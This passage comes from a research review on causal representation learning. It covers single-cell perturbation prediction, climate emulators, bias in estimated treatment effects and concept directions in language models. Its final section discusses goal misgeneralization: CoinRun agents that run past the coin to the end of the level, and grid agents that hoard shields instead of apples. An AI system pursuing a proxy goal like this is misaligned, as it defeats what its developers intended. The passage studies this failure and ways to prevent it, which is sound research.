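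During training, the model pairs an edited cell with a randomly chosen unedited one and penalizes differences between their background codes. The theorem's remaining condition is that these codes end up identical. This assumption fits a screen poorly, because the paired cells have different backgrounds. An encoder that gave every random pair identical background codes would have to give all cells the same background code, losing the information it was supposed to recover. In practice, the penalty has a small weight, and the need to reconstruct each cell works against this collapse. In a simulation with four responsive and seven background latents, adding the penalty raised the MCC of the responsive latents from 0.81 to 0.86 and the R² of the background latents from 0.66 to 0.97.

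Jiang and colleagues then repeated the test on unseen pairs from the Norman screen. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) with 105 latents. SENA is a more interpretable variant of the 2023 model by Zhang and colleagues, and SAMS-VAE is another method based on sparse shifts.

| Method | Arrows between latents | Error on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SENA | Yes | 0.848 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 0.608 |
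| sVAE+ | No | 0.566 |
| SAMS-VAE | No | 0.463 |
| PerturbedVAE without alignment | Yes | 0.463 |
| PerturbedVAE | Yes | 0.447 |

PerturbedVAE has the lowest error, so it meets the standard of better prediction against other CRL methods. But without the alignment penalty, it only matches SAMS-VAE, which has no causal graph among its latents. The methods differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of the causal graph, but the results give no sign that the graph alone improves prediction.

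The biological check is again weak. Jiang and colleagues point to known links in the learned graph, such as one from TP73 to CDKN1A, a gene that helps stop cell division. In their list of latent programmes, TP73 belongs to a group of 13 genes and CDKN1A to a group of 27. An arrow between these groups could match any of 351 links between individual genes, so finding one known link among them is unsurprising. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions are generally untestable on real biological data.

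### Simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep models with very simple rules for predicting the effects of gene edits. Five are foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of cells: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The other two are GEARS, which uses known relations between genes, and CPA, an autoencoder that combines the effects of separate edits. None of the seven is a CRL method with an identifiability guarantee.

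For pairs of edits, the simple rule adds the two separate effects:

predicted expression = y_A + y_B − y_0

where y_A and y_B are the average expression after each single edit and y_0 is the average in unedited cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If a gene has a level of 5 normally, 6 after the first edit and 7 after the second, the rule predicts 8 after both. The deep models trained on all the single edits and half of the 124 pairs in the Norman screen. All of them had a substantially higher error on the other pairs than the additive rule, which uses no pairs at all.

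The additive rule cannot predict interactions, where two edits together have an effect different from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified only 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair of edits and a measured gene, or about 4%. The deep models predicted these interactions no better than a rule that always predicts no change.

Another test covered edits to genes that were not edited in the training data. No deep model consistently beat a linear model or the average over the training edits. The best predictor was a linear model that used data on the test edits from a screen of a different cell line. Data from interventions therefore helped more than large collections of unedited cells, as CRL researchers would expect, but a linear model was enough to use them.

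The benchmark is not direct evidence against CRL, but Jiang and colleagues ran the comparison it lacks, training only on single edits. The table gives their results for unseen pairs of edits over 5,000 genes.

| Measure | Additive rule | PerturbedVAE | GEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the observed average expression (lower is better) | 2.54 | 3.72 | 4.68 |
| Correlation between predicted and observed changes | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
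| Error against individual cells (lower is better) | 0.442 | 0.449 | 0.586 |

The additive rule does better on all three. Jiang and colleagues reply that PerturbedVAE has a much higher R² for individual cells, 0.98, while the additive rule has a negative one. This is hard to accept as an advantage because, under the usual formula, the method with the smaller squared error on the same data also has the higher R², so the two R² values can hardly measure the same thing. Jiang and colleagues also argue that the additive rule should fail for pairs of edits that interact strongly, which is plausible but needs to be tested on such pairs.

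### Later comparisons

Part of the later debate is about how to score predictions. Slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025), where Huber works, warn that systematic differences between edited and unedited cells inflate the correlation between predicted and measured changes. If almost every edit stresses the cell in the same way, a model can score well by predicting that shared response, without capturing anything specific to the edited gene. *Systema* (2025), by Viñas Torné and colleagues, proposes measuring each prediction relative to the other edits instead. Across ten datasets, it reports that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. Miller and colleagues, whose reply the slides also discuss, argue that deep models do beat uninformative baselines when the metrics can separate good predictions from bad ones.

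*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) calls the debate ill-posed because benchmarks mix easy edits with hard ones. On nine CRISPR datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, but a better model could still improve on many of the others. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models have an advantage.

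Predicting how new cell types will respond to perturbations is also difficult. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, compared 13 methods on 25 datasets, and none generalized consistently across cell types. None of the 13 was a CRL method. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports that, on four datasets for a similar task, a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep ones.

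The best case so far for a causal model comes from *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (Lorch, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The model's latent variables are the noise-free expression levels of the measured genes, so it does not have to discover higher-level variables. A network describes how each gene's level drifts over time in response to the others, which allows feedback loops. An edit changes this drift, and the cell then settles into a new steady state. The model was trained on single edits and some pairs of edits from two screens, then used to predict the remaining pairs.

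The model predicted the full distribution of cells better than most rivals on roughly 80% or more of the unseen pairs. Only a method that adds a learned correction to the additive rule did about as well on the Norman screen. The model's gain over the additive rule was largest where edits had unexpected joint effects, and there was no gain where one edit explained most of the result. One would expect this pattern if modelling the mechanisms helps, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the causal structure from that of other features of the model, such as its treatment of measurement noise.

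Lorch and colleagues also checked the predicted causal links against a genome-wide screen. For 66% of the 50 strongest links, editing the first gene significantly changed the second, compared with a base rate of about 14%. When they left edits to the supposed causes out of the training data, the strongest links still matched such changes 2.7 times as often as the base rate. The model therefore meets the standards of prediction and agreement with biology better than the earlier models. But an edit also changes genes further down a causal chain, so this check cannot show that the links are direct.

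### Climate patterns without interventions

Climate scientists, by contrast, cannot set a region's rainfall and observe the effects. The single-parent decoding method of Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues instead relies on the time order of the data and on the assumption that the measurement at each location depends on only one latent. Suppose a northern station records 2S_1 and a southern one records 3S_2. After the 45-degree rotation, the northern reading would be √2(S′_1 − S′_2), which depends on two latents, so the assumption excludes the rotated model.

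On real records of sea-level air pressure, the method grouped locations into largely connected regions, even though it received only time series, not map coordinates. This grouping agrees with the physical expectation that nearby places share weather patterns. The result is weaker evidence for the causal arrows between regions, because there is no true causal graph to compare them with.

Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues built a climate emulator, a fast substitute for a physical climate simulation, on the same idea. They trained it on surface temperatures from two such simulations. Small errors can accumulate when a model uses its own predictions as input, so they added a filter that favours predictions with a realistic spatial pattern. They also checked whether long runs reproduced the variability of the original simulations, including El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific.

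This tests agreement with physics more thoroughly than a map of regions does. But two models with different arrows can produce the same time series, as in the lamp and door example, so realistic variability does not establish that the graph is correct. Researchers could run a stricter test by imposing a warm Pacific in a physical simulation and comparing the effects elsewhere with those the emulator predicts for the same intervention.

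### Ants and biased treatment effects

A representation can also distort a causal estimate even when the causal question is easy. Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*. In a randomized experiment, they applied microparticles to garden ants and filmed whether nestmates groomed them. Because the treatment was randomized, the difference in grooming between treated and control groups estimates its effect. The only remaining task is to detect grooming in the video, and human annotations provide the ground truth.

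If a network reads the videos, the bias of the estimated effect is

average error in treated videos − average error in control videos

where an error is the predicted amount of grooming minus the true amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grooming occurs in 30% of treated frames and 10% of control frames, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. One network makes no mistakes on control frames but misses a third of the grooming in treated ones. It is right on 95% of all frames, yet it estimates an effect of only 10 points. Another network errs on 10% of the frames in each group, half of them false alarms and half misses. It is right on only 90% of frames, but its errors cancel and it estimates the effect correctly.

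Cadei and colleagues compared 6,480 models built on pretrained image networks. The choice of which videos to label and how to model them significantly affected the estimated effect, and accuracy at classifying grooming did not reliably predict the bias in that estimate. They also showed that turning predicted probabilities into yes-or-no labels can add bias. For example, if 100 frames each have a 40% chance of showing grooming, averaging the probabilities gives the correct rate of 40%, while applying a 50% cutoff gives zero.

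The study does not test CRL methods, because it does not try to recover latent variables or predict the effects of new treatments. But its results can be checked more strongly than those of the cell and climate studies, because people can watch the videos and count. It also gives a practical reason to judge a representation by how well it estimates the causal quantity a scientist wants. A researcher who labels a small random sample from each of the treated and control groups can estimate the bias directly, without knowing whether the network's coordinates correspond to anything in the ants.

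## What large pretrained models learn without causal objectives

The image networks in the ant study were pretrained without a causal objective, as are nearly all large image and language models. If such pretraining already recovered the latent variables, or made models robust without recovering them, explicit CRL would be unnecessary.

### Recovery from pairs of images

Besides matching the outputs for a pair of related inputs, such as two altered copies of one photograph, contrastive learning pushes the outputs for unrelated inputs apart. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that this can recover latent variables under the following assumptions:

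- The latents lie on a sphere of radius 1, with every region of the sphere equally likely.
- If one input has latents S, the density of its partner's latents S′ is proportional to exp(κ S·S′), where S·S′ is the dot product and κ sets how close partners tend to be.
- The mixing function is injective.
- The encoder's outputs lie on a sphere too, and training reaches the lowest possible loss with unlimited unrelated examples.

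At the lowest loss, the encoder's outputs correctly predict which inputs are likely to be partners. That likelihood depends only on the angle between the latents, so the encoder has to preserve every angle. Suppose three scenes lie on a circle at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. The encoder may place them at 45, 75 and 135 degrees, or in mirror image, but the gaps between them must remain 30 and 60 degrees. It therefore recovers the latents up to a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

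In simulations with ten latents, a linear regression on the encoder's output predicted the true latents with an R² of 0.994, compared with 0.997 for a network trained on the true values. R² stayed above 0.98 when Zimmermann and colleagues broke several of the assumptions. In three settings where the true or the assumed distribution of pairs was the same in every direction, R² was above 0.99 but the encoder separated the latents poorly, with an MCC of only 0.44 to 0.60. A differently shaped loss can remove the rotation, but choosing it requires some knowledge of how the latents differ within a pair.

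The assumption that all regions of the latent space are equally likely does not fit causally linked variables, such as the finger and block whose positions had a correlation of 0.8. In the simulations, moderate departures from this assumption did little harm. Recovery of the latents fell sharply once their overall distribution was more concentrated than the distribution of latents paired with a given input, because related and unrelated pairs then look alike.

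### Recovery from class labels

Image classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted probability of each class matches its true probability given the image. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves that minimizing cross-entropy can recover latents up to a linear map. The proof assumes that the latents lie on a sphere and that the mixing function is injective. Each class c has a central point v_c, and the latent vector S of its members has a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·S). The classes must be numerous and spread out enough, and training must reach the lowest possible loss.

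The reason is that a classifier with the right probabilities has to do more than name the right class. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(a | X) / P(b | X)] = κ (v_a − v_b)·S.

For example, if κ is 2 and three classes have centres at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), an image with latents (0.8, 0.6) has a log ratio of 0.4 between the first two classes and 3.2 between the first and third. These ratios give S_1 = 3.2/4 = 0.8 and S_2 = 0.8 − 0.4/2 = 0.6. The final layer of a classifier is linear, so the layer before it has to contain the latents in linear form.

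In simulations with 100 classes and κ = 10, R² was 0.998 for five latents, 0.972 for ten and 0.821 for twenty. With five latents and κ = 50, R² fell to 0.655. A likely reason is that classes this tight hardly overlap. In the example above, κ = 50 would make the second log ratio 80, which is too extreme to estimate from any finite sample.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the object in an image, then tried to recover other factors from the networks with a linear predictor. On photographs of objects on a robot arm, the predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with horizontal position and 0.71 with vertical position, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 for predictions from the raw pixels. From networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, most human-annotated factors could be recovered at better than chance. Some, such as unusual brightness, could also be recovered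 from an untrained network, so recovering a factor does not always show that the network learned it in training.

Both theorems establish recovery only up to a linear map, which is just the first step in the proof by Buchholz and colleagues. Such recovery is enough for some purposes, such as extrapolating to a new dose. But neither theorem gives a causal graph or determines what the encoder will output for images unlike those in training.

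### Concept directions in language models

In many language models, the difference between the internal vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as though gender had its own direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains how predicting the next token (a word or part of one) could produce this. It assumes that text reflects hidden on-or-off concepts and that each token corresponds to exactly one combination of them. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves gender open.

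The network assigns a vector f to the context and a vector g to each token, and a token's probability is proportional to exp(f·g). It follows that

f(context)·[g(king) − g(queen)] = log [P(king | context) / P(queen | context)].

Suppose gender is independent of all other concepts and 60% of the people mentioned are men. The ratio is then 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.41, for both king and queen and man and woman in every context that leaves gender open. The two difference vectors have the same product with every such context vector, so they can differ only in directions that none of those contexts use.

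Jiang and colleagues also prove a second theorem that does not require independence, which is a strict condition. The theorem covers gradient descent, the usual training procedure, on a simplified part of the problem with the context vectors held fixed. As training continues, the angle between the difference vectors for one concept shrinks towards zero. Simulated data produced linear directions as predicted, and tests on the language model LLaMA-2 agreed with some of the theory. For simplicity, they assumed a one-to-one link between tokens and concepts, which is unrealistic for an ambiguous word such as "bank".

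Finding a direction for gender in a model's representations does not show what gender affects. It also does not guarantee that changing the direction will change the model's output. Reizinger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, likewise distinguish between finding a direction and being able to change the output through it.

### Coverage as an explanation of robustness

CLIP, an image model trained to match 400 million web images to their captions, was much more robust than earlier image classifiers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five explanations for this: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss.

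Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model that does equally well on unshifted ones. Ordinary models typically lost about 12 percentage points on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP lost about 6. If both scored 75% on the original test set, the ordinary model would score 63% on the new one and CLIP would score 69%, so CLIP's effective robustness would be 6 points.

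Fang and colleagues isolated the role of language by matching 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original text from Flickr. Networks trained on the photographs with this text were no more robust than networks trained on the same photographs with class labels. Variety in the training images explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness advantage.

Varied training data might help a network learn better general features, or it might simply mean that the training set already contains images like those in the test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) supports the first explanation. It found that removing training images that closely resembled the test images did not significantly reduce performance.

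But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that the pruned training set still contained, by a conservative count, about 12 million sketches, paintings and similar pictures. A model could have learned what drawings look like from these, even without near-copies of the test drawings. They built a classifier to separate photographs from drawings and used it to assemble a training set of 57 million natural images. CLIP trained on this set did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings. The set's smaller size may have lowered accuracy somewhat, but earlier work cited by Fang and colleagues found that randomly shrinking a training set doesn't change effective robustness.

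The two results are compatible, since familiarity with a style may matter a great deal even if near-copies matter little. Together they support the view that broad data can replace a causal objective for shifts the data cover. They are only weak evidence that CLIP learned which properties of an object stay the same when its style changes, because a model that knew this should have needed fewer drawings.

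### The case against relying on scale

An argument from the alignment literature holds that larger models and more data will not be enough. It has four premises:

1. Some causes of what a model has to predict are missing from its input.
2. Training minimizes average error on a fixed dataset, so the model uses any correlation that those missing causes create.
3. More data from the same mixture of conditions leaves the correlation in place.
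4. People then use the model to choose actions, and actions can break the correlation.

The conclusion is that such models will suffer from causal confusion, meaning that they treat a correlate of an outcome as a cause. In the standard example, sunny weather leads people to wear shorts and buy ice cream, but the model observes only the clothes and the purchases.

In an invented example, a person wears shorts on 90% of sunny days and 30% of cloudy ones, and buys ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones. Wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream. The training data contain equally many days from two cities, one with sun on 80% of days and the other on 20%.

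| | Sunny city | Cloudy city | Both cities together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ice cream on days with shorts | 75% | 40% | 63% |
| Chance of ice cream on days without shorts | 35% | 12% | 19% |
| Chance of ice cream if someone makes the person wear shorts every day | 66% | 24% | 45% |

A model given only whether a person wears shorts does best on average by predicting a 63% chance of a sale for people in shorts and 19% for everyone else. Both numbers are wrong in both cities, and a thousand times more data would only bring the model's predictions closer to them. The error is worse for an ice cream seller who uses the model to plan, because the seller would expect handing out shorts to raise the chance of a sale by 44 points, when it would have no effect.

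### Context, written experiments and practice

The first premise is weaker for a model with a long input. Suppose the prompt lists ten earlier days in the same city, with ice cream on eight of them. Ice cream is sold on 66% of days in the sunny city and 24% in the cloudy one, so if the days are independent, the record favours the sunny city by about 650 to 1. Ordinary training rewards inferring the city because doing so lowers the average training error. The model can then predict 75% instead of 63%. But knowing the city doesn't correct the plan to hand out shorts, because the two predictions still differ within the sunny city, at 75% and 35%. The model would also need to know the weather, or know that weather is the common cause.

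A large model might infer the weather from its effects. If ten on-or-off variables all depend on the weather and are otherwise independent, a model that includes the weather needs 21 probabilities to describe them. A model without it may need up to 1,023. Training a model with limited capacity to predict many things therefore favours discovering the hidden cause, but it doesn't determine the direction of causation. A model in which one of the ten variables causes the weather, and the weather causes the other nine, also needs 21 probabilities and fits equally well.

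Text can supply the missing direction. It contains reports of experiments, explanations of why things happen and warnings that correlation is not causation. To predict the results section of a paper on a clothing experiment, a model has to predict what happened after someone intervened. A fixed dataset of text therefore contains more than passive observations, and the second premise no longer implies that the model must get the effect of shorts wrong.

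A model that can explain the difference between observing something and choosing it may still confuse the two when it acts. Suppose the chance of sun in a cloudy city is 20%, and seeing someone in shorts raises it to 43%. If the model itself chose the shorts, the chance should stay at 20%. A model trained only to continue records of other people's behaviour has been trained to make the first inference, and could wrongly apply it to its own choices.

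Training a model on the results of its own actions addresses this more directly. Developers now train many language models this way, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as running code. An agent that handed out shorts on 100 randomly chosen days and none on another 100 would easily discover a 44-point error, because chance differences would be only about 7 points. This training corrects errors only about actions that the agent tries and whose results affect its reward. For other actions, the agent still depends on what it learned earlier. Proponents of the argument are least certain about how well such later training can repair earlier confusion.

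The argument is therefore strongest for a model that learns from passive records, sees little context and then has to act in an unfamiliar setting, and much weaker for one that has read about the relevant experiments and practised similar actions. Which description fits a current frontier model on a given task needs testing, and the studies of CLIP and LLaMA-2 are not enough because those models had far less training of this kind. In their January 2026 review, Moran and Aragam still list connecting next-token prediction with causal objectives as an open challenge.

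### Recovering only selected concepts

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise that starts from the linear directions in pretrained models. It defines a simple concept as a direction a in the latent space. An input with latents S has the concept to degree b if a·S = b. For example, a might stand for redness and b for how red an object is.

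The learner gets one ordinary dataset and several filtered ones, such as images that mostly show dark red objects. The filter may be noisy. The learner can recover each chosen concept, up to order, scale and shift, if the mixing function is injective and differentiable, the directions that represent the concepts are linearly independent, and the datasets vary enough. For n simple concepts, n + 2 datasets are enough under mild conditions. Recovering five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional latent space would take seven datasets, whereas most guarantees for recovering the whole space would require about 1,000.

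Filtering data is much easier than intervening, but it gives less causal information. In the cloudy city, selecting days when people wear shorts also selects sunny days, while making people wear shorts does not change the weather. The theorem therefore allows "shorts" and "sunny" to be recovered as concepts, but it does not show which one affects the other.

Rajendran and colleagues applied the idea to LLaMA, assuming that the model already had a linear direction for truthfulness. They modified an existing method that adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state to make its answers more truthful, replacing the vector with a matrix so that the change could depend on the current state. If two answers scored 0.2 and 0.9 on a truthfulness scale with a target of 1, they would need shifts of 0.8 and 0.1, so no single vector could bring both to the target. In preliminary experiments, the matrix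 improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common falsehoods.

Such steering is better evidence than a linear predictor because it alters an internal variable and tests whether behaviour changes as expected. But it is still evidence about what causes the model's answers, and a model could have an internal variable that controls truthfulness while being wrong about what causes what in the world.

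### Adding causal constraints where they are needed

Li and colleagues also propose that a causal constraint is worth adding to an ordinary task when several arrangements of the latent variables serve the task equally well and the choice between them matters. Their example is predicting the next frame of a video. If every influence takes at least one frame to act, prediction itself gives a direct signal about the relevant variables. But if one joint of a body constrains another within the same frame, a representation that mixes the two joints may predict the video well and still lead to wrong predictions about the effect of intervening on either one.

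The first case is slightly less favorable than this rule implies. In the earlier film of a lamp and a door, every influence took one frame, and a rotated model still predicted the video perfectly.

Experiments on CausalVerse kept the causal constraint fixed and varied the training task. On videos of a robot, the MCC ranged from 0.08 for filling in hidden parts of the image to 0.36 for contrastive learning. On images of a ball on a slope, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.62 for the same two tasks. R² was much higher, between 0.69 and 0.94, so the representations kept most of the information without separating it. Ordinary training methods can evidently help CRL, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the causal constraint contributed, because the constraint was the same in every run.

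Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for relying mainly on implicit methods, such as varied data and training across environments, and adding explicit causal constraints to selected pathways. They consider it impractical to specify one causal graph for a whole large model. They think explicit constraints make the most sense where someone has to decide which influences are acceptable.

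One simulated model predicts whether a hospital patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Age affects both laboratory results, which are a legitimate basis for prediction, and insurance type, which is not. Removing every trace of age would discard useful medical information, while a causal graph lets the designer block only the route through insurance. Hospitals also leave measurement artifacts in the data, which predict readmission in training but not in a new hospital.

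A method that used the graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method with only partial causal knowledge, trained across several hospitals, did better on an unseen hospital. This is a single invented system, so it shows that the combination can work but doesn't establish how often. It also goes against the idea that a more explicit causal model is always more robust.

Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that implicit methods also have a weakness. If all training environments share the same hidden cause in the same proportions, a spurious correlation will look stable. For example, data from ten cities that all had sun on 80% of days would show the same 75% chance of ice cream with shorts in every city, so training on that data would give no reason to distrust the correlation.

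### Separating causal knowledge from coverage

A model that is highly accurate under many shifts may have learned the causal mechanisms, which Richens and Everitt proved is necessary for a wide enough range of shifts, or it may have seen similar conditions in training. To tell which, researchers need to test it under a condition that is absent from the training data but whose result can be deduced from that data.

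In a simple experiment, researchers would simulate both cities and replace weather, shorts and ice cream with invented names, so that no text about the real variables could reveal the answer. They would train three identical models from scratch on equally large datasets that record all three variables. Each model would then predict the chance of ice cream in the cloudy city when a person is made to wear shorts, without that day's weather as input. The correct answer is 24%, but a model that treats the intervention as an ordinary observation would predict 40%.

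| Training data | Answer expected from coverage alone | Answer expected from causal knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records only | 40% | 24% or 40%, since both fit the data |
| Ordinary records and interventions on the weather | 40% | 24% |
| Ordinary records and interventions on shorts | 24% | 24% |

The middle row is decisive. Its training data contain no interventions on shorts, but they show that changing the weather changes both clothing and ice cream sales, so weather must be a cause of both. Since clothing and ice cream sales are independent once the weather is known, shorts have no effect on sales. A model that answers 24% has combined these facts instead of recalling a similar case. Repeating the test with many different causal graphs would rule out a lucky guess or a general tendency to ignore correlations.

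Researchers could then alter the middle model's internal variables. Altering the one for weather should change its predictions for both clothing and ice cream, while altering the one for shorts should not change its predictions for ice cream. They could also give a current frontier model a version of the first test without retraining it, by putting the simulated records in its prompt. Success would show that the model can work out the effect of an intervention from unfamiliar data. To find out whether it uses that ability when it acts, the researchers would have to give it a task, such as raising sales, and see whether it spends its budget on shorts.

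## Whether causal representations would prevent goal misgeneralization

An agent can predict the effects of its actions correctly and still use that knowledge to pursue the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It can happen even if the developers rewarded the right thing every time.

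### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022). It used the platform game CoinRun, in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

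The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Apparently the two parts had learned different wrong goals, with the actor learning to move right and the critic learning to value the wall.

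Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing the coin, and more variation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

They also describe a case in which the training data did contain evidence against the wrong goal. An agent on a grid gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing but destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They had received points for apples and never for shields, but favouring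 shields had worked well enough in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

### Applying CRL to human preferences

One proposal in the alignment literature is to use CRL to build a causal model of what people want, without replacing deep learning or trying to model everything. An agent with such a model could ask for demonstrations in situations designed to separate two features that usually occur together. It could also represent its uncertainty about features it can't observe, and relearn only the mechanisms that change in a new environment. The suggested starting point is a simple grid world in which the agent can observe everything except the person's preferences.

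Proponents concede that causal representation learning is immature and that finding causal relations is hard even when the variables are known. They also concede that the methods may require too many resources compared with ordinary deep learning, that no method can separate two features that are perfectly correlated in the data, and that the research might advance AI capabilities more than safety. The most important concession for goal misgeneralization is that an agent may learn a good model of human preferences without acting on it.

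For CRL to prevent goal misgeneralization in this way, three things have to be true:

- A method can separate the relevant variables, such as the coin's position and the end of the level.
- Training attaches the agent's goal to the right variable.
- The goal stays attached to that variable when conditions change.

Most CRL research is about separating the variables. CoinRun shows why that isn't enough.

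### Two goals with the same reward

Suppose an agent knows the exact positions of the coin and the end of the level, and represents them separately. The table shows the points it would earn by pursuing each, assuming an agent heading for the end doesn't hit the coin by accident.

| Level | Coin's position | End of level | Points for seeking the coin | Points for seeking the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
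| Training level 1 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Training level 2 | 85 | 85 | 10 | 10 |
| Training level 3 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Test level | 40 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level earn the same reward in training, so the rewards give the agent no reason to choose the coin. If C is the coin's position and E is the position of the end, the agent could also head for any weighted average wC + (1 − w)E, because C equals E in training and every value of w gives the same target. In the test level, w = 0.5 would send the agent to position 65, which has neither the coin nor the end of the level.

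A CRL method trained on these levels can't separate the two positions either, because they never differ. Unrewarded video of other levels could solve that problem by showing coins in other places, but the agent still couldn't learn from it which position earns points.

When several goals fit the training data equally well, which one the agent learns depends on which the network and its training procedure favour. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour instead of shape. Representing colour and shape as separate variables would not have given the agent any information about which one its designers cared about.

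An agent whose goal is tied to the right variable can still fail if its encoder incorrectly encodes unfamiliar combinations, as encoders did in the experiments with simple shapes. If the encoder encoded a coin at position 40 as being at 85, an agent seeking the coin would run past it. An observer could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the agent had the wrong goal.

### Training on the levels that break the tie

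If 2% of levels have the coin away from the end, an agent that always seeks the end averages 9.8 points and one that seeks the coin averages 10. These levels break the tie by only 0.2 points, so training that stops slightly short of the best possible score could still produce the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Suppose scores are scaled from 0 to 1 and training guarantees only an average score within ε of the best. An agent that pursues the wrong goal can meet that guarantee if at most a fraction ε of levels distinguish the two goals.

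One alternative is to train for the worst level instead of the average one. An adversary finds levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable score, is high, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the coin and always goes to the end of the level has a regret of 0 when the coin is there and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary would keep choosing levels with a moved coin. If training brings the highest regret within ε of its minimum, the agent's score is within ε of the best in any mixture of the available levels, however rare the levels with a moved coin were.

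Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. In two of them, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one, while in the third, 1% was enough. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer such levels. The strongest method combined an adversary that edits levels with an exact calculation of the best possible score. It worked at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, but the calculation requires a solver for each game. With a practical estimate of regret instead, the same adversary did worse than standard training in a game about keys and chests, because agents rarely reached a score high enough to show what was possible.

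When the adversary's edits could create levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, the adversary could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original training set had no such levels. Moving the cheese in a maze without changing the walls is an intervention on one variable, so this success supports part of the case for causal methods. But the agent didn't need a causal representation to benefit from the intervention. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare distinguishing levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

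These experiments also provide some evidence about the value of separated variables. The agents saw a 15-by-15 grid of on-or-off values in several layers, which makes objects much easier to find than pixels do. Standard training still often produced the wrong goal, so difficulty recognizing the objects is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Where intervention corrected a causal mistake

The best evidence in favour of the proposal comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking from the light, so on the road it brakes only when the light is already on and drives badly. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to detect pedestrians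 instead, and it drives well. This problem, called causal confusion, also came up in the argument about passive pretraining data.

Results they cite from a driving simulator show the same pattern. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better on held-out data than one without it. But it drove only 145 units of distance on average, compared with 269 for the other network, and had about twice as many collisions.

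To correct such mistakes, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act using any subset of the variables. A set of n variables has 2^n subsets, or about a billion for 30 variables, so the agent tries only some of them in the environment and records the total reward each time. A regression then estimates how much each variable helps. In two control tasks where the researchers had added the previous action as a misleading variable, the method found the true causes within tens of episodes.

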